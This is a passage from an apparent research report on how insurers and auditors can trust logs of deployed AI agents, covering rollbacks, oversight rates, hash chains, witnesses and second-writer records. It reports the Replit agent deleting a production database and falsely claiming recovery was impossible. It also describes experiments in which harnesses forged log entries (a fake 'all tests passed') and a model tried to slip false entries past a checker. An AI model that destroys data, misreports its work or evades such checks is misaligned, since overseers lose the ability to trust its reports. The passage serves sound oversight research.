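Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever performs the rollback must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Disclosures fail the last condition. If the agent emails one shopper's address to another, deleting the message from the outbox doesn't make the recipient forget the address. In a draft list of 536 agent tools, they labelled 203 as having some effect and 115 of those as irreversible in their broadest use. The labels are uncertain, since one of the two authors, reviewing 148 of them with AI assistance,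 agreed with only 75.

Other actions can be compensated for but not undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, and classes completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible. The retailer may persuade a shopper to return $340 paid by mistake, but the return is a new payment that depends on the shopper.

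A successful rollback may also undo much less than the word suggests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from an agent's conversation undoes neither a file change nor a request already sent to another system. Restoring the agent can even duplicate an effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes restored agents that send a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the receiving server treats as new. The retailer could then pay the $340 again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could undo external effects. The log entry should therefore specify whether the rollback covered the conversation, the retailer's data or an outside system.

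The Replit agent that deleted a production database also shows why an agent's statement about recovery can't replace this evidence. In July 2025, after wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, the agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. In posts quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said it couldn't recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database, and that the rollback then worked. The news site The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

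An insurer who relied on the agent's message would have recorded a total loss. An agent can also report a recovery that never happened, which would be worse for anyone deciding whether to pay a claim. Lemkin's account is better evidence than the agent's message because he had the recovered data, but a restore record from the hosting platform and a comparison with an earlier backup would be better still.

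A count of 35 rollbacks could mean that the agent made many mistakes or that cautious staff reversed anything doubtful. A count of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed the mistakes, or that the retailer had no way to undo anything.

### Rates and the mix of work

Totals are hard to compare without a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the result. The retailer had 4.3 escalations per 100 cases. If it starts sending delivery questions to the agent and cases double to 200,000, the rate could fall to about 2.2 even though the agent handles refunds the same way. Reporting refund escalations per refund request would avoid this.

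The type of work also affects which direction is bad. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that many high-risk actions often indicate trouble in coding tasks, whereas in customer service a record with few actions may come from an agent that failed because its rules stopped it from acting. They add that the same write action can be harmless for one customer and catastrophic for another that runs financial operations. (Whether any of these signals predicts an insurer's losses is a separate question.)

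Published measurements of deployed agents have the same difficulties. In February 2026 Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and often detected human involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat 73% as an upper bound. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls per task. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so a company could report less oversight than its competitor just because it gives its agent harder work.

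Anthropic found that people also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. An auditor who saw only one of these records could mistake fewer approvals for weaker oversight, or more interruptions for a worse agent. Anthropic explains the pattern as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds.

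Product settings can change these figures more than user behaviour does. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced individual approvals with an automated check as the default for many Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A graph of interruptions covering that date would show a sharp drop even if the model had not changed.

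The harm rates under the two settings also need to be compared carefully. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Nobody assigned users to a setting at random, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions under the automated check, its percentage would be lower even with the same number of harmful sessions. In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that the check was better than constant requests for confirmation, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still have gone ahead.

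### What zero violations can show

An operator may report that it found no violations at all. Suppose the retailer's 100,000 cases are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a violation. The probability of seeing none is then (1 − *p*) to the power of 100,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 100,000

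If the true rate were higher than 3 in 100,000, a quarter with no events would happen less than 5% of the time. For any large number of cases *n* with no events, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

This bound assumes that the retailer detects every violation. If its detector catches only a fraction *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). If it catches half, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. If it catches the same fraction of violations as Anthropic's testers caught of dangerous commands, the bound rises to about 22 in 100,000. The retailer could estimate *s* by planting known violations and counting how many the detector finds. If the harness never logs refunds issued without a grant, and the detector reads only that log, *s* is zero and the clean record provides no bound.

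The denominator should also contain only cases in which the violation could have occurred. A case about a late parcel, for example, can't involve a refund above $200 sent without a grant. With 4,000 large refunds, the bound is 3 in 4,000, or 75 in 100,000. With either denominator, the expected number of undetected problems in a quarter like the last one could be as high as about three, but a brand whose cases are mostly expensive returns should use the rate per large refund.

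Independence is the least realistic assumption. One faulty permission rule can affect hundreds of refunds, and a fraudster who finds a trick that works will repeat it. If the 100,000 cases came in 1,000 groups of 100, and every case in a group passed or failed together, the retailer would have only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound would be a hundred times higher, at 3 in 1,000. A new model version or a higher refund limit also makes the bound a weaker guide to the next quarter, because the clean cases came from a different system.

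### The four signals compared

| Signal | What an entry can establish | Who else may have a record | Safe and unsafe explanations of the same count | Fields that help separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The harness recorded a request and a response | The service that received the call | High: more customers, or repeated payments and needless access to data | Recipient, amount, target, case, attempt number, the service's own identifier |
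| Permission escalations | The agent asked for more authority, and someone granted or denied it | The authorization server; the receiving service for the action itself | Low: the agent stays within a narrow role, or it already has broad permissions | Authority needed and requested, decision, use, expiry, settings in force |
| Refusals | A model, filter, person or service declined something | The service, if the request reached it; perhaps the model's provider | High: working controls or routine blocks, or an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions | Who declined, reason, requested action, link to later attempts, final outcome |
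| Rollbacks | Someone attempted a restore, and the command may have finished | The platform that holds the data | Low: few mistakes, or mistakes that nobody noticed or could undo | What the rollback covered, state before the action and before and after the restore, effects that remain |

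## How can a log be protected against later changes?

An auditor who reads the retailer's log in December needs to know whether it still contains the entries that the harness wrote in July. Cryptography can reveal that entries were deleted, but only to someone who has kept something to compare the log with. It can't prevent the deletion, as Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). Prevention requires storage that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

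### Four refunds

Suppose the log contains four refunds, of $240, $340, $510 and $275, and nobody approved the $340 one. If the harness signs each entry separately, an intruder who lacks the signing key can't change $340 to $190 without invalidating the signature. But the intruder can delete the whole entry, and the other three signatures will remain valid. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an individual IETF draft (Mih, 2026), points out that an outsider can't tell a log with entries deleted this way from a complete one.

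A hash chain reveals deletions from the middle of the log, because each hash also covers the one before it. Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data:

h₁ = H(refund 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ refund 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ refund 3)
h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ refund 4)

The harness signs each hash and stores it with its log entry. If an intruder deletes the entry for the $340 refund, h₃ no longer matches the remaining entries. But deleting the last entry, the $275 refund, leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

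The retailer holds the signing key, so it could still delete the $340 refund, recompute the hashes for the two later refunds and sign them again. A computer could do this for a whole quarter's log within minutes, and the new chain would contain no trace of the old one.

To prevent this, the retailer has to give another party a checkpoint, a signed statement of the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. If the insurer holds "four entries, h₄", the retailer can't change, remove or reorder any of the four refunds without producing a mismatch. Entries written after the checkpoint aren't protected until the next one.

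| Change | Signed entries | Signed hash chain | Chain with a checkpoint held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder without the key edits the $340 refund | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The same intruder deletes the $340 refund | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The same intruder deletes the last refund | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| The retailer deletes the $340 refund and rebuilds the rest | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
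| The retailer changes a refund before sending the checkpoint | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested a bare hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event. The simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes, but a dishonest operator could, so the chain would do worse against one than it did in this test.

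### If an intruder steals the key

Schneier and Kelsey designed a log that protects old entries even from an intruder who takes over the machine that writes it. The machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

key 2 = H(key 1), key 3 = H(key 2), and so on.

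An intruder who arrives after the fourth refund finds only key 5. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover keys 1 to 4 to forge the entries for those four refunds. Deleting the last refund's entry doesn't help either, because a replacement would need key 4. The trusted computer holds key 1, so it can work out every later key and detect the tampering the next time it receives the log.

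This property is called forward integrity. Crosby and Wallach explain in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that it assumes whoever runs the log is honest until the break-in. A retailer that planned to cheat could keep a copy of key 1 and use it to forge entries. Whoever runs the trusted computer could also forge entries, so an insurer in that role would hold evidence it could have made up itself.

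Checkpoints held outside the company also limit the damage from a stolen signing key. The thief can sign new checkpoints, but Mih notes that any rewrite of older history will conflict with the checkpoints that others already hold.

### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

To check one refund against a hash chain, an auditor needs every later link up to the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype did the same job with a 3 KB proof, using a structure based on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left:

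```
              root = H(ab ‖ cd)
             /                 \
      ab = H(a ‖ b)       cd = H(c ‖ d)
       /       \           /       \
      a         b         c         d
    $240      $340      $510      $275
```

The letters a to d are the hashes of the four refunds, and the checkpoint now contains the root. To prove that the $340 refund is in the log, the retailer gives the auditor that entry together with a and cd. The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a to get ab, combines that with cd, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. This inclusion proof takes two hashes for four entries, three for eight, and one more for each further doubling. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

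A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with exactly the entries in an earlier one. If the retailer's log grows from four refunds to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the hash that covers the four new refunds. An auditor who holds both roots needs only the hash of the new refunds to check that the old entries are unchanged. Proofs for other log sizes need only a few more hashes.

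These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that the retailer can tamper with the entries a checkpoint covers if it knows nobody will examine that checkpoint. They want auditors to check frequently and to collect checkpoints from more than one source.

### Different histories for different readers

Checkpoints are collected from several sources because the retailer could keep two logs. It could show the insurer one that omits the $340 refund and, in a dispute over that refund, show the payment company one that includes it. Both logs can grow for years and pass every consistency proof, since each is consistent with its own past. This deception, called equivocation or a split view, is discovered only when somebody compares checkpoints from the two logs.

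Independent parties called witnesses do this comparison routinely. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed for a log and co-signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. It never needs to see the entries. In Mih's design, a witness must refuse a checkpoint that fails this test and treat the failure as evidence that someone has changed the log. A service that only timestamps checkpoints offers weaker protection, because it would stamp both of the retailer's versions.

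The insurer can require several signatures in case some witnesses are dishonest. Suppose it accepts a checkpoint only if four of five named witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so the retailer could get two versions of the log accepted only if at least three witnesses signed both. With *m* witnesses and *n* required signatures, at least 2*n* − *m* witnesses must sign both.

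This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small hardware witnesses held by trusted custodians. One team, TrustFabric, operates the whole network, and the article calls for more organisations to run their own. A witness that the retailer runs adds nothing, and Mih classes it as a replica. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. Companies could do the same. For example, a brand that uses the retailer's support agent could record the retailer's hash every night.

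### From web certificates to agent logs

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. A browser trusts a website's certificate because a certificate authority has signed it, but a careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency requires public, append-only logs of certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie et al., 2021) explains that the logs let interested parties, such as the site's owner, find a bad certificate, but don't stop an authority from issuing one.

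Most agent logs lack two features of that system. A site's owner can recognise a certificate they never ordered, but the retailer's log is private and few outsiders would notice a suspicious refund. Major browsers also reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, whereas a refund reaches the shopper whether or not the harness logs it. The payment company could make logging necessary by rejecting any refund that arrives without proof of a log entry.

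The IETF has generalised the model as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), set out in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which became a published standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its registration rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed proof of registration, which others can verify without contacting the service. If the content is too sensitive to send, the issuer can register a statement about its hash. The standard warns that issuers can register false statements, or only statements that suit them, and advises outsiders not to accept a statement without proof of registration.

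*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft that expired in October 2026, adapts the architecture to agents. The operator is the issuer, and an independent custodian runs the transparency service. The draft states that its guarantees are void if one company plays both roles, and Emirdag concedes that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate anything. The custodian must reject a record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture or whose sequence number is out of order. Emirdag holds that a gap in the numbers can reveal a suppressed record even if an attacker controls the recording software, but this works only if the software numbered the record before dropping it.

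Emirdag's custodian receives a signed record of every significant action, while Mih's witnesses receive only checkpoints. Checkpoints would be cheaper and more private for the retailer, but the witnesses couldn't supply the entries if the retailer lost its log or refused to produce it. An insurer worried about missing evidence after a large loss might reasonably insist on a custodian.

### What protection costs, and whether a blockchain helps

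*Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these parts in a working prototype. It separates the content of each event, which it can encrypt, from a short record that contains the content's hash. It chains the records, builds a Merkle tree over every batch of 100 and joins the tree's root, M, to the result for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder then posts the result, Rₜ, to a public blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain and no single company can secretly rewrite. Each result depends on the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible break in the sequence.

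On one Apple computer with simulated agent work, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds. The retailer's half a million tool calls a quarter would need roughly three minutes of computing and 256 MB of storage, so computing time and storage are poor reasons to leave a log unprotected.

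The prototype's developers measured the computation that each blockchain posting required and projected the cost from assumed fees. At those fees, posting the retailer's 5,000 batches would cost about $34,000 on Ethereum itself, but only about $11.50 on a network built on top of it. The retailer makes a tool call about every 16 seconds, so a batch of 100 would take 27 minutes to fill, and someone could still change its entries during that time. Batches of ten would cut the delay to under three minutes but raise the total cost on the cheaper network to about $115.

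The developers argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain lets two companies settle a dispute without agreeing in advance on whom to trust. They compared it with signed summaries, transparency logs and timestamping authorities, but not with logs that have several independent witnesses, and they didn't test any of the alternatives. An outsider also needs another source to learn which blockchain account belongs to the retailer. If nobody establishes this beforehand, the retailer could post two logs from two accounts and later present the more flattering one.

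A blockchain therefore adds little to good witnesses for an insurer and a policyholder, because their contract can name the witnesses and state how often the retailer must send checkpoints. The paper itself accepts that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is more useful when one company's agent passes work to a stranger's agent and the two companies later have a dispute. It can also preserve a checkpoint after the retailer and its witnesses have closed down, but the checkpoint is useless unless somebody has also kept the log entries.

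### What a witnessed log proves

With independent witnesses, an outsider who receives the log can establish that its entries existed by a given time and have not changed since. If the retailer discovers in September that 300 refunds lacked a grant, it cannot remove the July entries without being detected.

The witnesses' signatures show only the latest time at which an entry could have been written. If witnesses sign a checkpoint at 10:30 that covers an approval stamped 10:02, the retailer could have invented the approval at 10:29. Mih puts the window for backdating at the declared interval between checkpoints plus the witnesses' delay, and requires operators to declare the interval so that others can notice a missing checkpoint. Like the retailer's own signature, the witnesses' signatures don't reveal entries that were false or missing from the start, and they don't show that this is the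 retailer's only log.

### When the law requires deletion

Append-only storage conflicts with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because removing an entry looks the same as tampering. The GDPR gives a shopper the right, in many circumstances, to have the retailer erase her data, and it limits how long companies may keep personal data. It makes exceptions, for instance for data that a company needs for legal claims, but they won't cover every entry indefinitely. Emirdag's draft forbids the custodian to delete records but leaves the custodian to work out how to handle erasure.

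The usual remedy is to put only hashes in the log and keep the content elsewhere. When the retailer deletes the content, the hash stays and the proofs still work, but an auditor can no longer confirm that the refund was for $340 or that it had a grant. A plain hash may not hide the deleted content, because someone who knows the shopper's order number could hash one likely amount after another until the result matched. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the content.

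Another option is for the retailer to keep the encrypted entry and destroy the key. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, and derives the batch key from a master secret. Destroying an event's key therefore achieves nothing while the retailer still has the batch key or the master secret, because it could derive the event's key again. Separate random keys would let the retailer erase one shopper's entry without affecting the others, but it would have to store and protect many more keys. According to the paper, whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

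Retention limits are easier to handle than individual requests because the retailer knows them in advance. Crosby and Wallach showed how to label the branches of a tree so that a company can delete old entries and still prove that it deleted only those an agreed rule allowed. For example, each branch could carry the latest expiry date of any entry below it. Once that date passes, the retailer deletes the entries and keeps the branch's hash and label. The insurer should agree to the dates before cover begins, since a policy that allows claims for two years is hard to administer if refund records are deleted after 90 days.

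## Does it matter who writes the record?

A hash chain or a witness can protect a log entry only after it is written, and in most agent systems the harness writes every entry. Dai and colleagues tested how far an outsider can trust such a record and whether a second record kept elsewhere helps. They worked with coding agents, whose harnesses do the same job as the retailer's.

An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but each wrote its own log, and the only extra protection was a checksum that one of them computed itself. The other thirteen kept no append-only log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict, and a model from another company also found no record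 that an outsider could check. The audit excluded products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code. An operator could still add an outside recorder to any of these frameworks.

### False records with valid hash chains

To test what a hash chain adds, the researchers gave one to a harness called aider, then made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, saying that the model had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because each hash covered whatever aider had written.

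The SWE-agent harness dropped tool calls from its records without any such interference. It accepts only one call per reply. If the model sends several, or uses an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and asks for another, saving neither the rejected reply nor its own rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 runs had at least one gap. SWE-agent didn't run the calls it rejected, so these gaps would matter less to an auditor counting completed refunds than to one checking what the agent had attempted. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, 33 had gaps or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

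### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could notice a false entry by reading closely. They had five harnesses attempt fourteen coding tasks twice each, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

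Three models then read the records of the first 140 runs. They correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. The readers did much worse at judging whether a record was true. To test this, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. They showed readers the originals and the altered copies separately.

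| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered records. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about 2% of the records Gemini flagged would be altered, and about 9% of those Sonnet flagged. Cruder changes would be easier to catch than these, which were so subtle that a model shown both copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time.

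Omissions were the hardest to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones as doubtful. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The models also overestimated how well their answers were supported. The share of citations they described as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check confirmed. An auditor who uses a model to summarise a log should therefore not rely on the model to establish that other evidence corroborates an entry.

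### A second writer

The alternative is to compare the harness's log with a record of the same events kept by a second writer, a party or component outside the harness's control. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and comparing the two records routinely.

Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at the two points that a harness cannot bypass. At the model boundary, a relay between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. At the environment boundary, where the agent acts on the outside world, the test system logged every program that started and every file that changed. For the retailer's agent, the environment boundary would include the connection to the payment company.

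The comparison checks each record against the other, as an auditor does to find missing and false entries. Suppose the model requests a $340 refund and the harness logs $190. Checking the second writer's entries against the log shows that the $340 request is missing, and checking the log's entries against the second writer's record shows that nobody requested $190. A program can do this without interpreting the entries, but it needs a short set of rules for each log format and some exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

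| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure in the first row is unreliable because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading those records. Most of the 37 flagged records ended with a tool result that the harness never sent back to the model. The researchers had anticipated this ending in one log format and exempted it, and they later extended the exemption to two more formats.

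The researchers finalized all the rules before the GPT-5.5 runs, so the zeros in the other rows are better evidence. The program flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared each one with the second writer's record of a different task, so the rules weren't simply too lax. It also reported missing calls in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent had really omitted those calls. The last row includes five omissions that the original scoring script missed because it couldn't read one harness's database export properly.

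The researchers then gave a model the rules and the second writer's record, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. The program caught all 65 false entries that used new text. It missed the other 35, which reused a genuine sentence from the same record, because it checked only that the second writer had seen the sentence. In a refund log, the equivalent would be attaching a copy of a real approval to another refund. A stricter version of the program, which normally lets each of the second writer's entries support only one entry in the log, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

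Recording at both boundaries turned out to be necessary. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record at the model boundary contained the same false result as the log. The environment record revealed the failure in all 11 runs where this happened, because the test program had ended with an error code. Similarly, if the retailer's harness changed a rejected refund to a successful one before passing the result to the model, only the payment company's record would show the rejection.

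### What the second writer missed

The comparison doesn't cover prompts, since neither boundary shows who wrote them. If someone added a fake message from a shopper, the program would not detect it. The program can also miss a change to the last tool result of a run, because that result never returns to the model. The environment record gives only the error code for that step, so it would reveal a failure logged as a success but not a changed amount.

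A bigger problem for an insurer is that the design assumes an honest operator. The researchers prevented the harness from writing to the second record or bypassing the relay, but a retailer that ran the whole system could rewrite both records. So they also obtained the model provider's stored copies of the 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the relay's record exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, all of which matched.

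These matches are strong evidence that the relay recorded the calls correctly, but weaker evidence that it recorded every call, because the researchers looked up each copy by its identifier. An auditor who used identifiers from the retailer would miss any call the retailer had hidden, so the provider would need to supply a complete list of the account's calls. The researchers also retrieved the copies within 24 hours, whereas an insurance dispute may begin a year after the loss.

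The study was small, with five coding harnesses, short tasks and a single operator, and nobody has shown that the same accuracy would hold for a support agent with 100,000 cases a quarter. Processing delay and storage are unlikely to be the obstacle. The relay added about a millisecond to each call, and the second record took up 2.8 times as much space as the logs it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. Without those repeated copies, the second record would have taken up 1.08 times as much space as the logs.

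Keeping a second record also creates another store of sensitive data. Zhao advises limiting the second record to the fields the decision rule needs. For large refunds, these might be the order number, amount, time and grant, but not the conversation.

### Receipts from the service that receives the call

When an agent's action reaches another company, that company can write a second record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the receiving service signs a receipt recording what it observed the agent do.

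1. The agent sends the payment company its request and an authorization token, a signed file that sets out its permissions. The token also contains a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner.
2. The payment company checks the token and either makes the refund or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt that gives the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the time, and whether the result was a success, an error or a denial.
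4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted version with its own key and posts it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signature and the proof that the log contains the receipt, and decrypts it.

An intruder who controls the agent can't redirect the receipts by substituting another encryption key, because the change would invalidate the token's signature. Stealing the payment company's signing key would be more serious, since the thief could sign false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore dates each receipt by when the log accepted it and rejects any that arrived after the company revoked the key, but forgeries logged before the revocation would still pass.

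On a laptop, a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify, and occupied 467 bytes. Creating receipts for all of the retailer's half a million quarterly tool calls would take under four minutes of computing and 234 MB of storage. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures exclude network delays and the cost of running a public log. The service could answer the agent first and post the receipt afterwards, so the shopper wouldn't have to wait.

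Other projects use the word "receipt" for weaker evidence. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. This catches calls the model invents, because the model doesn't have the signing key, although the operator does. Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft, defines receipts as records of what an agent "was recorded as doing", which leaves open whether the record is accurate. To settle disputes about whether a message arrived, *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) requires a receipt signed by the receiver, not just a log entry.

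### How an insurer or auditor could use the receipts

Sello is meant for an owner who doesn't trust whoever runs the agent. If a small brand hires the retailer to handle its support, the brand could hold the decryption key and check the retailer's account of the refunds. But when the retailer runs an agent for itself, it is both owner and operator, and no one else can read the receipts.

An insurer that knew the token's hash could still count the receipts from the payment company, since the hash and the identifier of the signing key aren't encrypted. It would need the retailer's cooperation or its own key to read the contents. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well as the owner, so the regulator could read it without the owner's help. The same method would work for an insurer, but nobody has built it into Sello.

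Without that extension, the retailer would have to decrypt the receipts and pass them on. The payment company signed the encrypted version, so the auditor would also need to confirm that the decrypted text came from that version. The retailer could hand over its decryption key, but this would expose every receipt encrypted to that key. Using a new key each quarter would limit the exposure to the period under audit.

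The auditor would need several other things:

- a full list of the agent's tokens, because receipts for an undisclosed token would not appear in the search
- the payment company's public key, from a source that the retailer doesn't control
- the original refund request, because the receipt contains only its hash, unless the payment company adds the amount in an optional field
- assurance that the log returned every matching receipt.

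Sello doesn't yet prove that a log has returned every receipt. If a log returned only ten receipts out of twenty, those ten would still pass every check. Figuera proposes that the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download and search the whole log, or services could post each receipt to several independent logs.

Even a complete set of receipts would not establish that a person approved every large refund, because the payment company sees the refund but not whether an employee approved it. For the email example, Zhao suggests that the mail gateway check the grant before delivering a message. A payment company could do the same and include the grant's number in its receipt, but the retailer would still run the authorization server that issued the grant. To remove that dependence on the retailer, an outside company would have to run the server.

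### Which writer to rely on

| Writer | What it sees | Whom it depends on | How it could mislead an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Nearly every step, including blocked attempts | The operator | The operator can make it omit or invent entries |
| Operator's gateway | Calls that pass through it, usually with their arguments | The operator, though perhaps a different team | The operator can edit its records or send calls another way |
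| Cloud host | Machines and network connections, but usually not the content of encrypted calls | The operator's fees, and often its logging settings | The operator can turn logging off or move work elsewhere |
| Model provider | Prompts, replies and requested tool calls | The operator's fees | It may hide its own model's failures, and it doesn't see calls to other models |
| Receiving service | The request that arrived and what the service did with it | Often the operator's fees, sometimes the same owners | It can sign false receipts, and it doesn't see actions elsewhere |

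The harness can record the most but is the least independent. A gateway is a useful check on the harness, but an outsider may be unable to tell its genuine records from ones invented later. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each agent request and authenticates messages with a key it shares with the user. Because the gateway holds that key, it could have produced any message itself, and the paper acknowledges that its records would not convince an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. Giving each user a private signing key would fix this, but it would be slower and require more key management.

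Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt systems, most of which sign with keys on the operator's side, and scored all seven as lacking a signature from the receiving service. This seems too harsh on Signet, since Figuera describes Signet's tool servers as signing responses with their own keys.

Which record to rely on depends on the dispute. The payment company's records are the best evidence of whether $340 left the account. The model provider's records are the best evidence of what the model requested, but the provider has a stake in the answer when an insurer asks whether the model caused a loss. An auditor could compare the two. If the provider recorded a request but the payment company has no matching refund, that is consistent with a blocked attempt. A refund with no matching request suggests that something other than the agent made the payment.

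### Collusion

Sello can't detect a false receipt if the service and the operator agree on it. Figuera assumes that at least one service involved is honest, and suggests treating a receipt as suspicious if other services should have seen the same action but issued nothing. This works for a purchase that involves a shop, a bank and a courier, but a refund may involve only the payment company, which leaves no other receipts to compare.

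A large payment company would risk its reputation and its licence by forging receipts for one retailer, but a service that the operator secretly owns would risk very little. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in digital currency. It shows that an interested party can manufacture payments almost for free, because an intermediary covers the transaction fees and nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls a payment. An operator could use the same method to collect validly signed receipts for work that never happened. An insurer should therefore find out who owns a service before relying on its receipts.

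### Missing receipts

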